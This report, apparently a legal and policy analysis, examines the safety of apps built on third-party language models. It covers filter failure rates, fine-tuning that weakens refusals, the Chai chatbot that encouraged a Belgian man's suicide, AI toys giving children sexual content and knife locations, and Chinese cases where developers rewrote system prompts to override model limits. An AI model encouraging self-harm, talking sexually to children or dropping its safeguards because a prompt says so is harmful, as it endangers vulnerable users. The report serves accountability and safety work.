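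If the builder adds an output filter that catches 80% of harmful replies but leaves out the reasoning model, 20 harmful replies reach customers. This assumes that the main model answers all 100 remaining harmful messages and that the two filters' errors are independent. The real number could be lower because gpt-oss would refuse some of the requests.

It could also be much higher, because filters tend to miss the same things. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 harmful messages are hard cases, written in languages that both filters handle badly. The input filter catches 120 of these and 780 of the other 800, so its overall rate is still 90%. The output filter catches 40% of the hard cases and 90% of the easy ones, so its overall rate is still 80%. But 80 of the 100 messages that get past the input filter are hard cases. The output filter stops only 32 of those and 18 of the 20 easy ones, so 50 harmful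 replies reach customers instead of 20.

The overlap may be worse when the guard model was built from the main model. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning gpt-oss, and Meta made Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, so each guard model may have the same weaknesses as the model it came from. Using the same guard model and policy to filter both inputs and outputs probably has a similar effect. A guard model from another developer might help, but the builder has to test that by running the same harmful examples through both filters and counting how many get past both.

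### What fine-tuning can undo

The retailer may want the bot to sound like its own support team, and it has years of old chats to train it on. Training on chats about late parcels and wrong sizes can make a model more willing to go along with harmful requests, even though the chats themselves are harmless. This is probably because the training adjusts the same weights that produce the model's refusals, and almost nothing in the data reinforces refusing. In nearly all the chats, an employee tries to do what the customer asked.

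Qi and colleagues had already reported this finding in 2023 in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, which Williams and colleagues cite.

OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss-safeguard give a more recent example. OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss to classify content, but because anyone could download the result and use it as a chatbot, it tested how safely the new model chatted. These are the shares of unsafe replies in the harder of its two tests:

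| Type of request | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, stated intent | 5.0% | 13.6% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Threatening hate | 10.2% | 17.2% |
| Non-violent illicit acts | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| Personal data | 11.2% | 7.5% |

After fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe replies to people who said they intended to harm themselves nearly three times as often, though OpenAI calls the losses minor. In the "access granted" test, the share of cases in which it followed the system message also fell, from 78.0% to 72.8%, and for the small model from 63.9% to 51.2%.

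If OpenAI lost some safety by training gpt-oss-safeguard, a retailer training a model on old chats could too. OpenAI was training the model to improve safety, and it had more expertise than almost any builder. The case is an imperfect test of harmless data, though, because a model that learns to recognise harmful content may well have seen plenty of it in training. OpenAI also advises against using gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot.

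Most support bots probably don't need fine-tuning. The retailer mainly needs the bot to have the right facts, and the app can supply those with each question. Fine-tuning can also make a model safer, and OpenAI suggests using it to make gpt-oss resist jailbreaks that a developer has run into. A builder who fine-tunes for either purpose has to measure how the model changed.

### Testing the finished app

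An easy test can miss the damage from fine-tuning. On OpenAI's standard test, the larger model's self-harm score rose from 99.5% to 100% after fine-tuning, so a builder that reran only that test would have become more confident in the model. The decline appeared only in harder conversations.

The retailer needs to test the whole app, with its system prompt, filters, functions and product data in place. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer 30B* calls for extra testing with data from the intended use whenever someone integrates a model, including a fine-tuned one, into a larger system. Meta also recommends building a dedicated test set for each use.

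For the support bot, that set should include both single messages and long conversations, in every language the shop serves. Some should contain harmful requests, but many should be ordinary, to check that the bot doesn't refuse harmless questions, such as those about kitchen knives the shop sells. The testers should plant hidden instructions in reviews and emails and check whether the bot acts on them. They should also compare its answers about returns with the shop's actual policy. To look for bias, they can send the same complaint under different names and see whether the bot offers the same refund.

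The retailer would need about 175 relevant conversations before the change and another 175 after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in unsafe replies from 5.0% to 13.6%, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need many more to detect a smaller rise. Even if 300 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

The retailer should rerun the tests whenever it changes something that could affect replies, such as the system prompt, the guard model's policy or the compression of the weights. This includes one-line edits to the prompt, because wording alone can greatly change a model's behaviour, as Fangcun's shutdown tests on DeepSeek showed.

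### After launch

The retailer should keep a log of conversations, since customers may do things nobody thought to test. The log should include each message and reply, any functions the model called, the filter results, and the version of every component. Without the version numbers, the retailer can't tell whether a bad reply came from the old prompt or the new one. Because chats contain names, addresses and sometimes more sensitive information, the retailer should also restrict who can read the log and delete entries once it no longer needs them.

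gpt-oss writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI chose not to train that reasoning to look acceptable, partly so that developers could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. For the same reason, it can contain invented or offensive material. OpenAI tells developers not to show it to users without filtering or summarising it. The retailer should keep it off customers' screens but can include it in the log.

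Reading random chats is a poor way to find out what the filters miss. In the illustration, 100 harmful messages are among 979,120 unflagged ones, or about one in 9,800. An employee who read 1,000 of these a day would find one roughly every ten days. It's quicker to send known harmful examples through a test copy of the app every day and see whether the filters still catch them. The log is much more useful for detecting bias. The retailer can check, for example, whether the bot offers refunds less often to customers who write in Polish.

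There is little agreed guidance on any of this. NIST's AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), which followed three CAISI workshops and a literature review, reports repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* lists gaps in standards, visibility of infrastructure and data sharing among the barriers. Neither the retailer nor an injured customer can therefore easily point to an accepted standard to show whether the retailer monitored enough. But the customer could quote NIST's announcement, which calls monitoring after deployment "a crucial practice", against a builder that did none.

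Customers can catch errors that filters can't. If the bot approves a return and the shop then rejects it, the customer will notice, and a report button next to each reply makes it easy to complain. Reports don't help against deliberate misuse, because a user who got the help they wanted with a fraud has no reason to tell anyone.

The bot should hand the chat to a person if a customer describes an injury from a product, threatens to harm themselves or disputes a large refund. It should include the chat history so that the customer doesn't have to start again. Escalation helps only if someone is on duty and either the bot or the filter recognises the situation or the customer asks for a human. If no one is on duty, the bot may have to give an emergency number instead.

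Finally, the retailer needs two switches, one that turns off refunds and other actions while the bot keeps answering questions, and one that replaces the whole chat with a contact form. The retailer should also keep the previous version of the app so that it can restore it if needed. The switches can't undo a harmful reply, but they can prevent more of them if the employees on duty, including at night and on weekends, are allowed to use them.

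## Companion apps and toys: what builders left unchecked

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a married father of two had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Eliza was the default character on Chai, a companion app whose chatbots act as friends, partners or confidants. The man was in his thirties and had become very anxious about the climate about two years earlier. Towards the end, according to The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023), he proposed sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged him.

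The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) identifies the model as GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, despite naming ChatGPT in its title. GPT-J had no refusal training, so the app had only the safeguards that its developer, Chai, added. Chai did fine-tune the model, but to make it more "emotionally engaging", according to Document Journal (2023).

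Those safeguards were weak. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of AI failures, includes an account of a test in which the app encouraged a reporter towards suicide. Neither that conversation nor an earlier one about suicide triggered an alarm or a referral to a helpline. Chai had a filter for sexual content, but users could turn it off. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) describes another test, in which the app gave suicide methods after very little prompting. Chai had only a handful of employees at the time, but a few people could build a word list that brings up a helpline number.

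One of Chai's founders, Thomas Rialan, said it "wouldn't be accurate" to blame the AI model, according to People. That is fair to EleutherAI, but it does little to excuse Chai, which chose the model, changed it and released it to the public. His co-founder William Beauchamp said that as soon as they heard of the death, they began work on a feature that would show users with suicidal thoughts a message urging them to seek help. A journalist at Motherboard, Vice's technology site, got past the feature fairly easily by telling Eliza that such options "didn't work".

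Whether the app caused the death is much harder to prove. The man's widow believes he would still be alive without it, and DailyO's *AI chatbot reportedly drove a Belgian man to suicide* reports that his psychiatrist agreed. They knew him, but nobody can know for certain what he would have done without Eliza, and he was in distress before he started using the app. The public account of the conversations rests on the widow's statements and the chat logs she gave to La Libre. The evidence that Chai lacked safeguards is stronger, because reporters got similar results themselves. In a negligence claim, his family would also have to show that a reasonable safeguard would probably have saved him. The Motherboard test suggests that a helpline message alone might not have been enough.

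### What four companies told Australia's regulator

Two and a half years later, on 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, questioned Chai about self-harm. It sent notices to Chai and three other companion services, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi, requiring each company to describe the safeguards it had in place between July and September 2025. In March 2026 eSafety published a summary of the answers, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

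eSafety did not test the apps or otherwise verify the answers. The companies had an obvious interest in looking careful, so their admissions that a check was missing are more believable than their claims to have one. eSafety also points out that it didn't pick these four because it thought them worse than their competitors.

The summary gives percentages of models, because each service used several:

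| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 33% | 44% | 17% | 0% |
| Commercial models as released | 0% | 22% | 67% | 0% |
| Commercial fine-tuned models | 52% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Community fine-tuned models | 15% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Input checks: new child sexual abuse material | 100% | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Input checks: self-harm and pornography | 100% | 33% | 50% | 0% |
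| Output checks: new child sexual abuse material | 89% | 22% | 50% | 0% |
| Output checks: self-harm | 89% | 22% | 17% or 83% | 0% |
| Output checks: pornography | 89% | 22% | 33% or 67% | 0% |
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | All models in use | All models in use | Some models | Some models |

"New" material here means material that nobody has yet confirmed and added to the databases used to recognise known images. Red-teaming means having people deliberately try to make a system fail. Nomi has two figures in two rows because eSafety's text and chart contradict each other.

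The output figures make Chai look worse than it was, because eSafety expected no output checks on some models, such as those that only read text aloud or do the checking themselves. These made up 67% of Chai's models and 11% of Character.AI's. Character.AI checked the outputs of all its models that needed it, and Chai checked the outputs of two-thirds of its models that needed it.

The percentages also count models rather than conversations. The smallest totals that fit the figures are six models for Nomi and nine each for Chai and Chub AI, so a gap of 11% at Chai may be a single model. If that model handles most of Chai's chats, the gap could affect most of them. Nomi's proprietary model was among those with no input checks for self-harm or pornography, and its main proprietary model had no output checks for pornography either.

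eSafety asked for the names of the models but published only these categories, which don't line up neatly with open and closed. Community fine-tuned models are the clearest case, since members of sites such as Hugging Face modify them and share them publicly. A commercial model could be either. Even "proprietary" can mislead, because Nomi told eSafety that it does no initial training. Its proprietary model must therefore have started as someone else's.

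Chub AI was the only one of the four that relied entirely on community fine-tuned models. It further fine-tuned 56% of them, and checked the new training data for child sexual abuse material on only 11%. It checked no outputs. Instead, it picked models it believed were less likely to generate adult content, but had no way to verify this. Choosing a model carefully is a sensible first step, but a builder that then alters the model can't assume the reasons for choosing it still apply.

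Chub AI's only input filter for new child sexual abuse material was a list of banned words and phrases, which it used on just over half its models. On some models, it also scanned uploaded images for known material. The company says it blocked explicit companions for Australian users from July 2025. Australians who searched for some companions then got a message that the law restricted the content in their country, followed by "Please use a VPN".

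One of Chai's safety gaps arose when an outside partner hosted one of its proprietary models and handled the safety mechanisms. According to Chai, the partner checked what users sent but not what the model returned. A builder that leaves safeguards to its host has to find out exactly which checks the host runs.

The answers on self-harm are the most troubling, given the Belgian case. eSafety found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message. Chai, however, said its app passed such messages to a separate model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety's summary includes both statements without reconciling them. If eSafety's finding is right, the safeguard Chai promised in 2023 was missing in 2025.

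It is hard to tell from complaint numbers which app was safest. Between July and September 2025, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm, Chai 28 and Nomi 2, but Character.AI has far more users and many more people to read reports. Chub AI's terms of service had no rule about encouraging self-harm.

In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 8% had used an AI companion, which eSafety estimates represents about 200,000 children nationwide. In the sample, 5% had used Character.AI, 1% Chai, 0.4% Chub AI and 0.3% Nomi. The last two figures each represent fewer than ten children. None of the four companies had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or on users stating their own age, and Chai took no action when it found users below its minimum age.

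### A duty to filter someone else's model

eSafety considers a company fully responsible for a proprietary model, including the data behind it. It accepts that a company using someone else's model may not know what the training data contained or how the developer fine-tuned it. But such a company still has "the ability, and responsibility, to filter user prompts", and to use tools that keep harmful material out of the outputs.

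This position ties responsibility to control and makes no exception for free or openly shared models. It's also hard to dispute on technical grounds, because an output filter checks the reply itself and can catch a sexual message to a child without anyone knowing which training documents produced it. Sexual content and self-harm are about the most predictable problems a companion app could have, so a builder can filter for them even though it can't filter for weaknesses nobody has discovered.

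Small companies have a better excuse for not testing every model than for not using filters, which even they can afford. Nomi had seven employees and told eSafety that its staff spent time on safety, though none worked on it exclusively. eSafety calls red-teaming every model best practice but acknowledges that some companies may lack the skills, budget or staff. A company without the resources to test six models could use fewer.

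eSafety's statement is a regulator's view, and no court has to adopt it. The binding rules are in Australia's online safety codes and standards. One set covers unlawful material, and requires companion services to report child sexual abuse material. Another, the Age-Restricted Material Codes, mostly took effect on 9 March 2026. According to eSafety's announcement of the findings, these codes require companion chatbots either to prevent sexually explicit and similar content or to introduce appropriate age checks. They must also provide crisis and mental health information.

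The Federal Court can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach. The announcement links that maximum to breaching a direction to comply, so a company may get an order before it faces a fine. The companies' answers describe a period before the age-restricted codes applied, so they don't show that any of them broke those codes. A company that gave the same answers now that the codes apply would be in a much worse position.

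### The companies' replies

eSafety asked whether the companies used sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, to notice when a conversation takes a bad turn. None of them did. Chai said it avoids the technique on purpose because it is "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". It uses classifiers that try to work out what the user is aiming at instead.

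Chai's concern is reasonable, because ghost stories and tragic romances are full of negative language, and users would soon learn to ignore a helpline that appeared after every sad scene. eSafety also concedes that some forms of sentiment analysis struggle with intent and coded language. But the Belgian man's conversations reportedly mixed a fantasy about saving the planet with a real intention to die, and software that is good at recognising fiction could miss someone like him. Each method should be judged by how many real crises it catches and how many stories it interrupts, but Chai gave eSafety only ratings of "high", "medium" or "low" for its tools' error rates.

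The others could say little more about whether their tools worked. Chub AI had no error rates. Nomi had measured some over a year earlier but no longer recorded them. Character.AI said its methods didn't produce one overall error rate, though it did measure how much harmful content its classifiers caught and how often they were right. Without such measurements, a builder can't tell whether its filter is more like the 90% filter in the retailer's example or the 69% one.

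Asked about sentiment, Nomi said that a well-trained language model notices distress on its own and responds with empathy. That may often be true, but this approach relies on the model to catch its own failures. Character.AI used a list of suicide and self-harm terms to direct users to help, and said it was developing a sentiment tool.

Three of the companies also fine-tuned their models on users' past conversations, but Chub AI did not. Companion chats are riskier training data than customer service messages about late deliveries, because they can contain the sexual or self-harm content that the builder wants to avoid. Chai and Character.AI said they screened the data for all three kinds of harmful content, while Nomi said it used a classifier to detect child sexual abuse material and self-harm.

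Since the inquiry, the companies have mostly changed who can get in:

| Company | Changes |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | Age checks for Australian users in early 2026, and no more chat for under-18s there |
| Chai | No free chat in Australia since 8 March 2026, redirection of some harmful messages, better reporting tools |
| Nomi | Promised further age checks, improved detection, added a hidden instruction to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm |
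| Chub AI | Blocked all Australian users from 1 October 2025 |

Chai's paywall will probably keep out many children, although a paid subscription doesn't prove that the user is an adult. Nomi's hidden instruction is easy to add and worth having, but it can't replace a filter. Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia protects users there unless they follow the company's advice about VPNs, and it doesn't protect users elsewhere.

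A builder may also go bankrupt before anyone can hold it to account. Brinsa writes in a personal blog post, *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, that Character.AI, which has faced a US lawsuit over a user's death, is in bankruptcy. A bidder has reportedly offered $10 million for assets including the app and the records of what people told it. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share whatever is left with its other creditors.

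### Kumma, a bear on a closed model

Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran by default on GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI. The case shows what a developer can do about a careless builder that depends on the developer's servers, but not how an open-weight model behaves.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys for its 2025 safety report, but could test only three of the four because one couldn't hold an internet connection. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kumma, running on GPT-4o, explained where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour, it also became sexually explicit and brought up new sexual topics unprompted. The researchers admit that a child is unlikely to ask their questions in the same way, but a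 child could encounter these topics without asking about them.

Kumma's owners could choose a different model through a web page. The bear gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match after the testers switched it to Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral. FoloToy therefore had at least two models to check, and OpenAI controlled only one of them.

The other two toys did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model of that name, changed the subject or said it didn't know. Miko 3, a small robot, usually referred the testers to a grown-up, and outside a special chat mode it seemed to keep no memory of earlier messages. That made it a duller companion, but it also kept conversations from gradually drifting towards sex, without relying on a filter. The testers couldn't determine which models these two toys used, so some of the difference may have come from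 the models rather than the makers' precautions.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG's findings came out. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said FoloToy had violated OpenAI's policies, according to Michigan Public (2025). EleutherAI could not have suspended Chai in the same way, because Chai had its own copy of GPT-J and did not need an EleutherAI account to use it.

Suspension has limits even for a closed model. A builder that already offers a second model can switch to it. OpenAI also acted only after a consumer group had bought the bear and published how the bear behaved, even though OpenAI says it monitors use of its services for violations, so a toymaker evidently shouldn't rely on that monitoring.

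FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys in 2025. When PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, FoloToy's Kumma bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The improvement shows that the bear's earlier behaviour wasn't an unavoidable result of putting a chatbot in a toy. It's unclear how much the suspension contributed, since FoloToy was also facing bad publicity and may have changed the model.

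In 2025, PIRG found that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which is marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers. Bad publicity and Alilo's promise of a "rigorous and detailed review" didn't fix the problem. In 2026 the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again, and also told users where to find bleach and knives. A $120 panda from GoLabs gave sexually explicit answers too, listed ten places to look for knives around the house and explained how to light a match. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, which a toymaker would miss if it tested only single questions.

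### Toys on models not meant for children

The bunny's makers advertised it as running on GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI was investigating in December 2025, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. For many other toys, nobody outside the company knows which model the toy uses. In January 2026 more than 100 organisations and experts complained about this in a letter described in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* (2026).

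Secrecy about which model a toy uses affects liability as well as shopping. A published test of a model can help an injured family show that a harm was foreseeable, but only if they can find out that the toy used that model. They may have to sue before they can get the maker's records.

In March 2026, PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewrite of an NBC News report. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, so the claims may not all be true. OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, and Google bars other companies from using Gemini in services aimed at under-18s.

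PIRG also signed up as a developer with several AI companies. Google, OpenAI and xAI did no substantive vetting of whether PIRG planned to serve children, while Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a system that acted like a children's teddy bear on Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's platforms. Landymore's summary of the finding, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, is that AI companies do little to police the developers who pay them.

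Closed models gave children little more protection at sign-up than open ones would have. OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers to help keep its services from harming minors.

Most toymakers add safeguards of their own, but these don't always work. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, found guardrails on sensitive topics in every toy it tested, yet 27% of the toys' outputs were not appropriate for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. That share depends heavily on what the testers asked, so the share a child hears at home may differ.

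Shops can stop selling a toy, which model developers can't, and several have recently done so. Belsky (2026) reported on 21 November, in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had removed toys that PIRG had flagged. Two days later, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show that they are safe. They had counted over 50 of these toys on Amazon's US site, and many listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. Ulanoff (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, that Amazon was also introducing tough safety checks for such toys.

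Britain may need similar checks. In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, Mortimer (2026) counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale there with no evidence of safety testing. A shop can demand test results for the finished toy whichever model it uses, and can stop selling the toy even if the maker runs its own copy of an open model. It can't change the toys it has already sold, so the child safety groups also asked for warnings and refunds.

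## Chinese court rulings on AlienChat and the Ultraman image platforms

Chinese courts have ruled against several builders who offered the public a model that someone else had trained. The sanctions range from 10,000 yuan in damages (about $1,400) to four years in prison. They vary partly because two of the cases concern copyright in a Japanese superhero and two concern pornography, which is illegal in China. They also depend heavily on whether the builder failed to add safeguards or disabled the ones the model came with.

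It is unclear whether any of the models was open-weight. The courts looked mainly at what the builder controlled, so much of their reasoning would also apply to a downloaded model.

### The 2023 measures

Most of these cases rest on China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Seven government departments issued the measures on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, according to *机遇与挑战｜生成式人工智能法律合规* (李, 2024). The measures put the duties on the "service provider", the company that offers an AI service to the public. That company is usually the application builder, even when another company trained the model.

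A service provider may have to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launching. It must not generate pornographic or violent content, and must take corrective action if such content appears. Linklaters' *China first AI output copyright infringement case* also lists duties to provide a complaint channel (Article 15) and warn users about risks (Article 4).

Corrective action can include retraining the model, which a builder can do if it has the weights but may be unable to do if it only has access through an API.

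### Guangzhou: the site that drew Ultraman

Ultraman belongs to the Japanese company Tsuburaya Productions, which licensed the character to a Shanghai firm, SCLA. A website called Tab offered AI chat and image generation using a third party's model. When SCLA asked the site for a picture of "Ultraman Dyna", the site produced one that closely resembled the character. SCLA sued for 300,000 yuan, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*.

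The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on 8 February 2024. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), it held that the site had itself infringed the copyright because the system had generated the images autonomously. The site argued that the third party was ultimately responsible for the images. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Awaken, the warrior of light* (2024) reports that the court rejected this argument, having identified the site as the service provider.

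The court used the 2023 measures to decide whether the site had taken reasonable care. It found that the site had no proper complaint channel, didn't warn users that they might infringe someone's rights, and didn't label its images as AI-generated. According to Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement*, the court said these duties exist because users often don't realise that a generated picture can infringe copyright, rights holders need somewhere to complain, and the public might mistake the picture for the original.

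All three safeguards are cheap, but none of them would have stopped the model from drawing Ultraman. Mondaq's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable of Copyright Infringement* describes a separate order requiring the site to make sure that users who typed Ultraman-related prompts in normal use would not get substantially similar pictures. Blocking the word "Ultraman" would probably not be enough, since a user could ask for Dyna instead. But "normal use" suggests that the site did not have to stop every determined user from getting such pictures.

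SCLA also asked for its images to be deleted from the training data, but the court refused because the site had not trained the model. The court awarded SCLA 10,000 yuan, a thirtieth of the amount requested.

### Hangzhou: users who trained their own add-ons

Twelve days after the Guangzhou judgment, SCLA filed another suit under its Chinese name, Shanghai Xinchuanghua. According to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024, and the city's Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling on 30 December.

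Shuimu's platform let users choose a base model, upload pictures and train an add-on called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An image model might contain a table, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the user trains only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as in W. The LoRA is small enough to share as a separate file, and anyone who combines it with the same base model can generate the character it was trained on.

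Training an add-on this way requires access to the base models' weights (W), so the platform must have held them or used a host that did. This is consistent with the models being open-weight but doesn't prove it.

The court treated the platform as a contributor because users had supplied the Ultraman pictures, trained the add-ons and shared the results. According to Hogan Lovells, the court accepted that the platform did not directly create or distribute the infringing content. Song and Wang report that a contributor is liable only if it knew or should have known what its users were doing and failed to take effective action.

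Shuimu would have had trouble claiming it didn't know about the infringement. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, Shuimu's homepage showed AI-generated pictures under "Recommendations" and "IP Works", and Ultraman is easy to recognise. The court rejected Shuimu's "safe harbour" defence, which normally protects a platform that hosts what others upload and removes infringing material when notified. It ordered Shuimu to stop the infringement and pay 30,000 yuan.

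In Guangzhou, by contrast, users supplied only a few words, and the model could already produce Ultraman images when the site connected to it. The distinction is sensible, though it can be hard to draw in practice. A builder that offers a ready-made Ultraman add-on alongside its own base model would look much more like the Guangzhou site. Shuimu was only a contributor, but it had to pay three times as much as the Guangzhou site.

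A platform can offer the same feature without being liable when users abuse it. In *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, Shanghai's Jinshan District People's Court found in 2025 that a user named Li had infringed copyright by training a LoRA on Medusa, a character from the series *Battle Through the Heavens*. Li had to pay 50,000 yuan. The platform was not liable because it had complied with its takedown duties, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025).

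Liang explains in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that Chinese courts now require fault before holding a provider liable for a chatbot's wrong answer. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim by a user whose chatbot had given a false address for a university campus and then "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The defendant had developed its own model, but a builder that had taken reasonable care could presumably also argue that it was not at fault.

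### AlienChat: a companion app and its system prompt

AlienChat was a companion app marketed to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support. Its makers released it on app stores in June 2023 and used a third party's large language model from outside China. News reports don't name the model. They say the app was "connected" to it, which suggests rented access, but the makers could also have run an open-weight model themselves.

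The police arrested two people in April 2024 after users reported the app. By then it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had taken 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees (Cao, 2026, *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*). In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted them of producing obscene materials for profit. One got four years in prison and the other got 18 months.

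The app had more than four million chats, too many to read, so examiners took a random sample of 150 paying users. They classed 3,618 of these users' 12,495 chats (29%) as obscene. The obscene chats came from 141 of the 150 users. If the sample was representative, paying users had about 580,000 obscene chats. The sample is weak evidence about the 92,000 people who used the app without paying, because they may have behaved differently.

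The makers had not trained the model, but they wrote its system prompt. The court found that they had repeatedly edited the prompt to override the model's limits, in effect telling the model that sexual content was welcome and that it could disregard morality and law. They also promoted the app by ranking popular characters and rewarding their writers, as 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) describes.

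The app's review process covered only the characters' background stories, not what users or the model wrote, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. The makers had also skipped the security assessment and the filing, although the court found that, as industry insiders, they knew about the 2023 measures.

### The appeal

The two defendants appealed to the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, which adjourned the first hearing on 14 January 2026 to get expert advice on the technology and held a second on 21 May. On 3 December, it upheld both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit, according to *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026).

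The authorities had disagreed about the right offence from the start. 刘 traces the case against one of the defendants:

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain the defendant | Producing |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating, plus illegal use of networks |
| Police pass the case to prosecutors | Producing, plus illegal use of networks |
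| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating |
| Trial court, September 2025 | Producing |
| Appeal court, December 2026 | Producing and disseminating |

"Producing" is the more worrying label for builders because it treats the company as the author of text that a model wrote at a user's request. The trial court had accepted that private chats lacked the features of dissemination, so the appeal court evidently took a broader view. Press reports did not give the reasons for the verdict.

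### What the defence argued

Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the defendants, said his client had edited the prompt to make the AI livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. The wording of the prompt made this hard to believe, and the trial court found that the edits served to make sexual conversations go more smoothly.

Zhou had a better argument about cause. According to South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), he said that foreign models of the time were prone to sexual replies anyway. The trial court had concluded that the model would not have kept producing obscene text without the edits, and Zhou asked the appeal court for experiments on the effect of the prompt. The obvious experiment would be to send the same user messages to the same model with and without the disputed instructions. If the share of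 obscene chats barely changed, the instructions could hardly have been the main cause.

An expert chosen by the court testified at the May hearing, mainly on whether large models have obvious defects, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026). Even if the expert had agreed with Zhou about the model, this argument would also have worked against Zhou, because a builder who says everyone knew the model drifted into sexual content is admitting to having had good reason to install an output filter.

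The defence also blamed the users, arguing that they had steered the conversations. It added that nobody else could see the chats and that it was hard to say who had suffered. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, thought it questionable to punish people who at most helped users generate pornography when the users themselves faced no charges. The trial court found the harm to society serious, citing the number of obscene chats and members and the money earned. Those figures show the scale of the activity, but they don't really address Yan's objection.

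Zhou also said, correctly, that the app was already running before the 2023 measures existed, but it kept running for about eight months after they took effect. He thought the authorities should have started with a warning, since the case demanded a lot of a start-up, "especially since we didn't develop the base model". His point about the base model would be stronger if the prosecution had concerned something hidden in the model's training, but the defendants wrote the system prompt themselves.

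### The Zhejiang convictions

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, answered the argument about users more fully. It convicted six people of producing obscene materials for profit in a case that became public in September 2026, according to the OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026).

The leader, Zheng, had been a core AI programmer at a large Chinese game company. In 2024 he came across a foreign erotic chatbot and decided to build a similar one. 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that the group rewrote system prompts and used other techniques to get past the sexual-content limits of a base model the report doesn't name. Customers paid to choose a character and chat with it, then spent credits on pictures.

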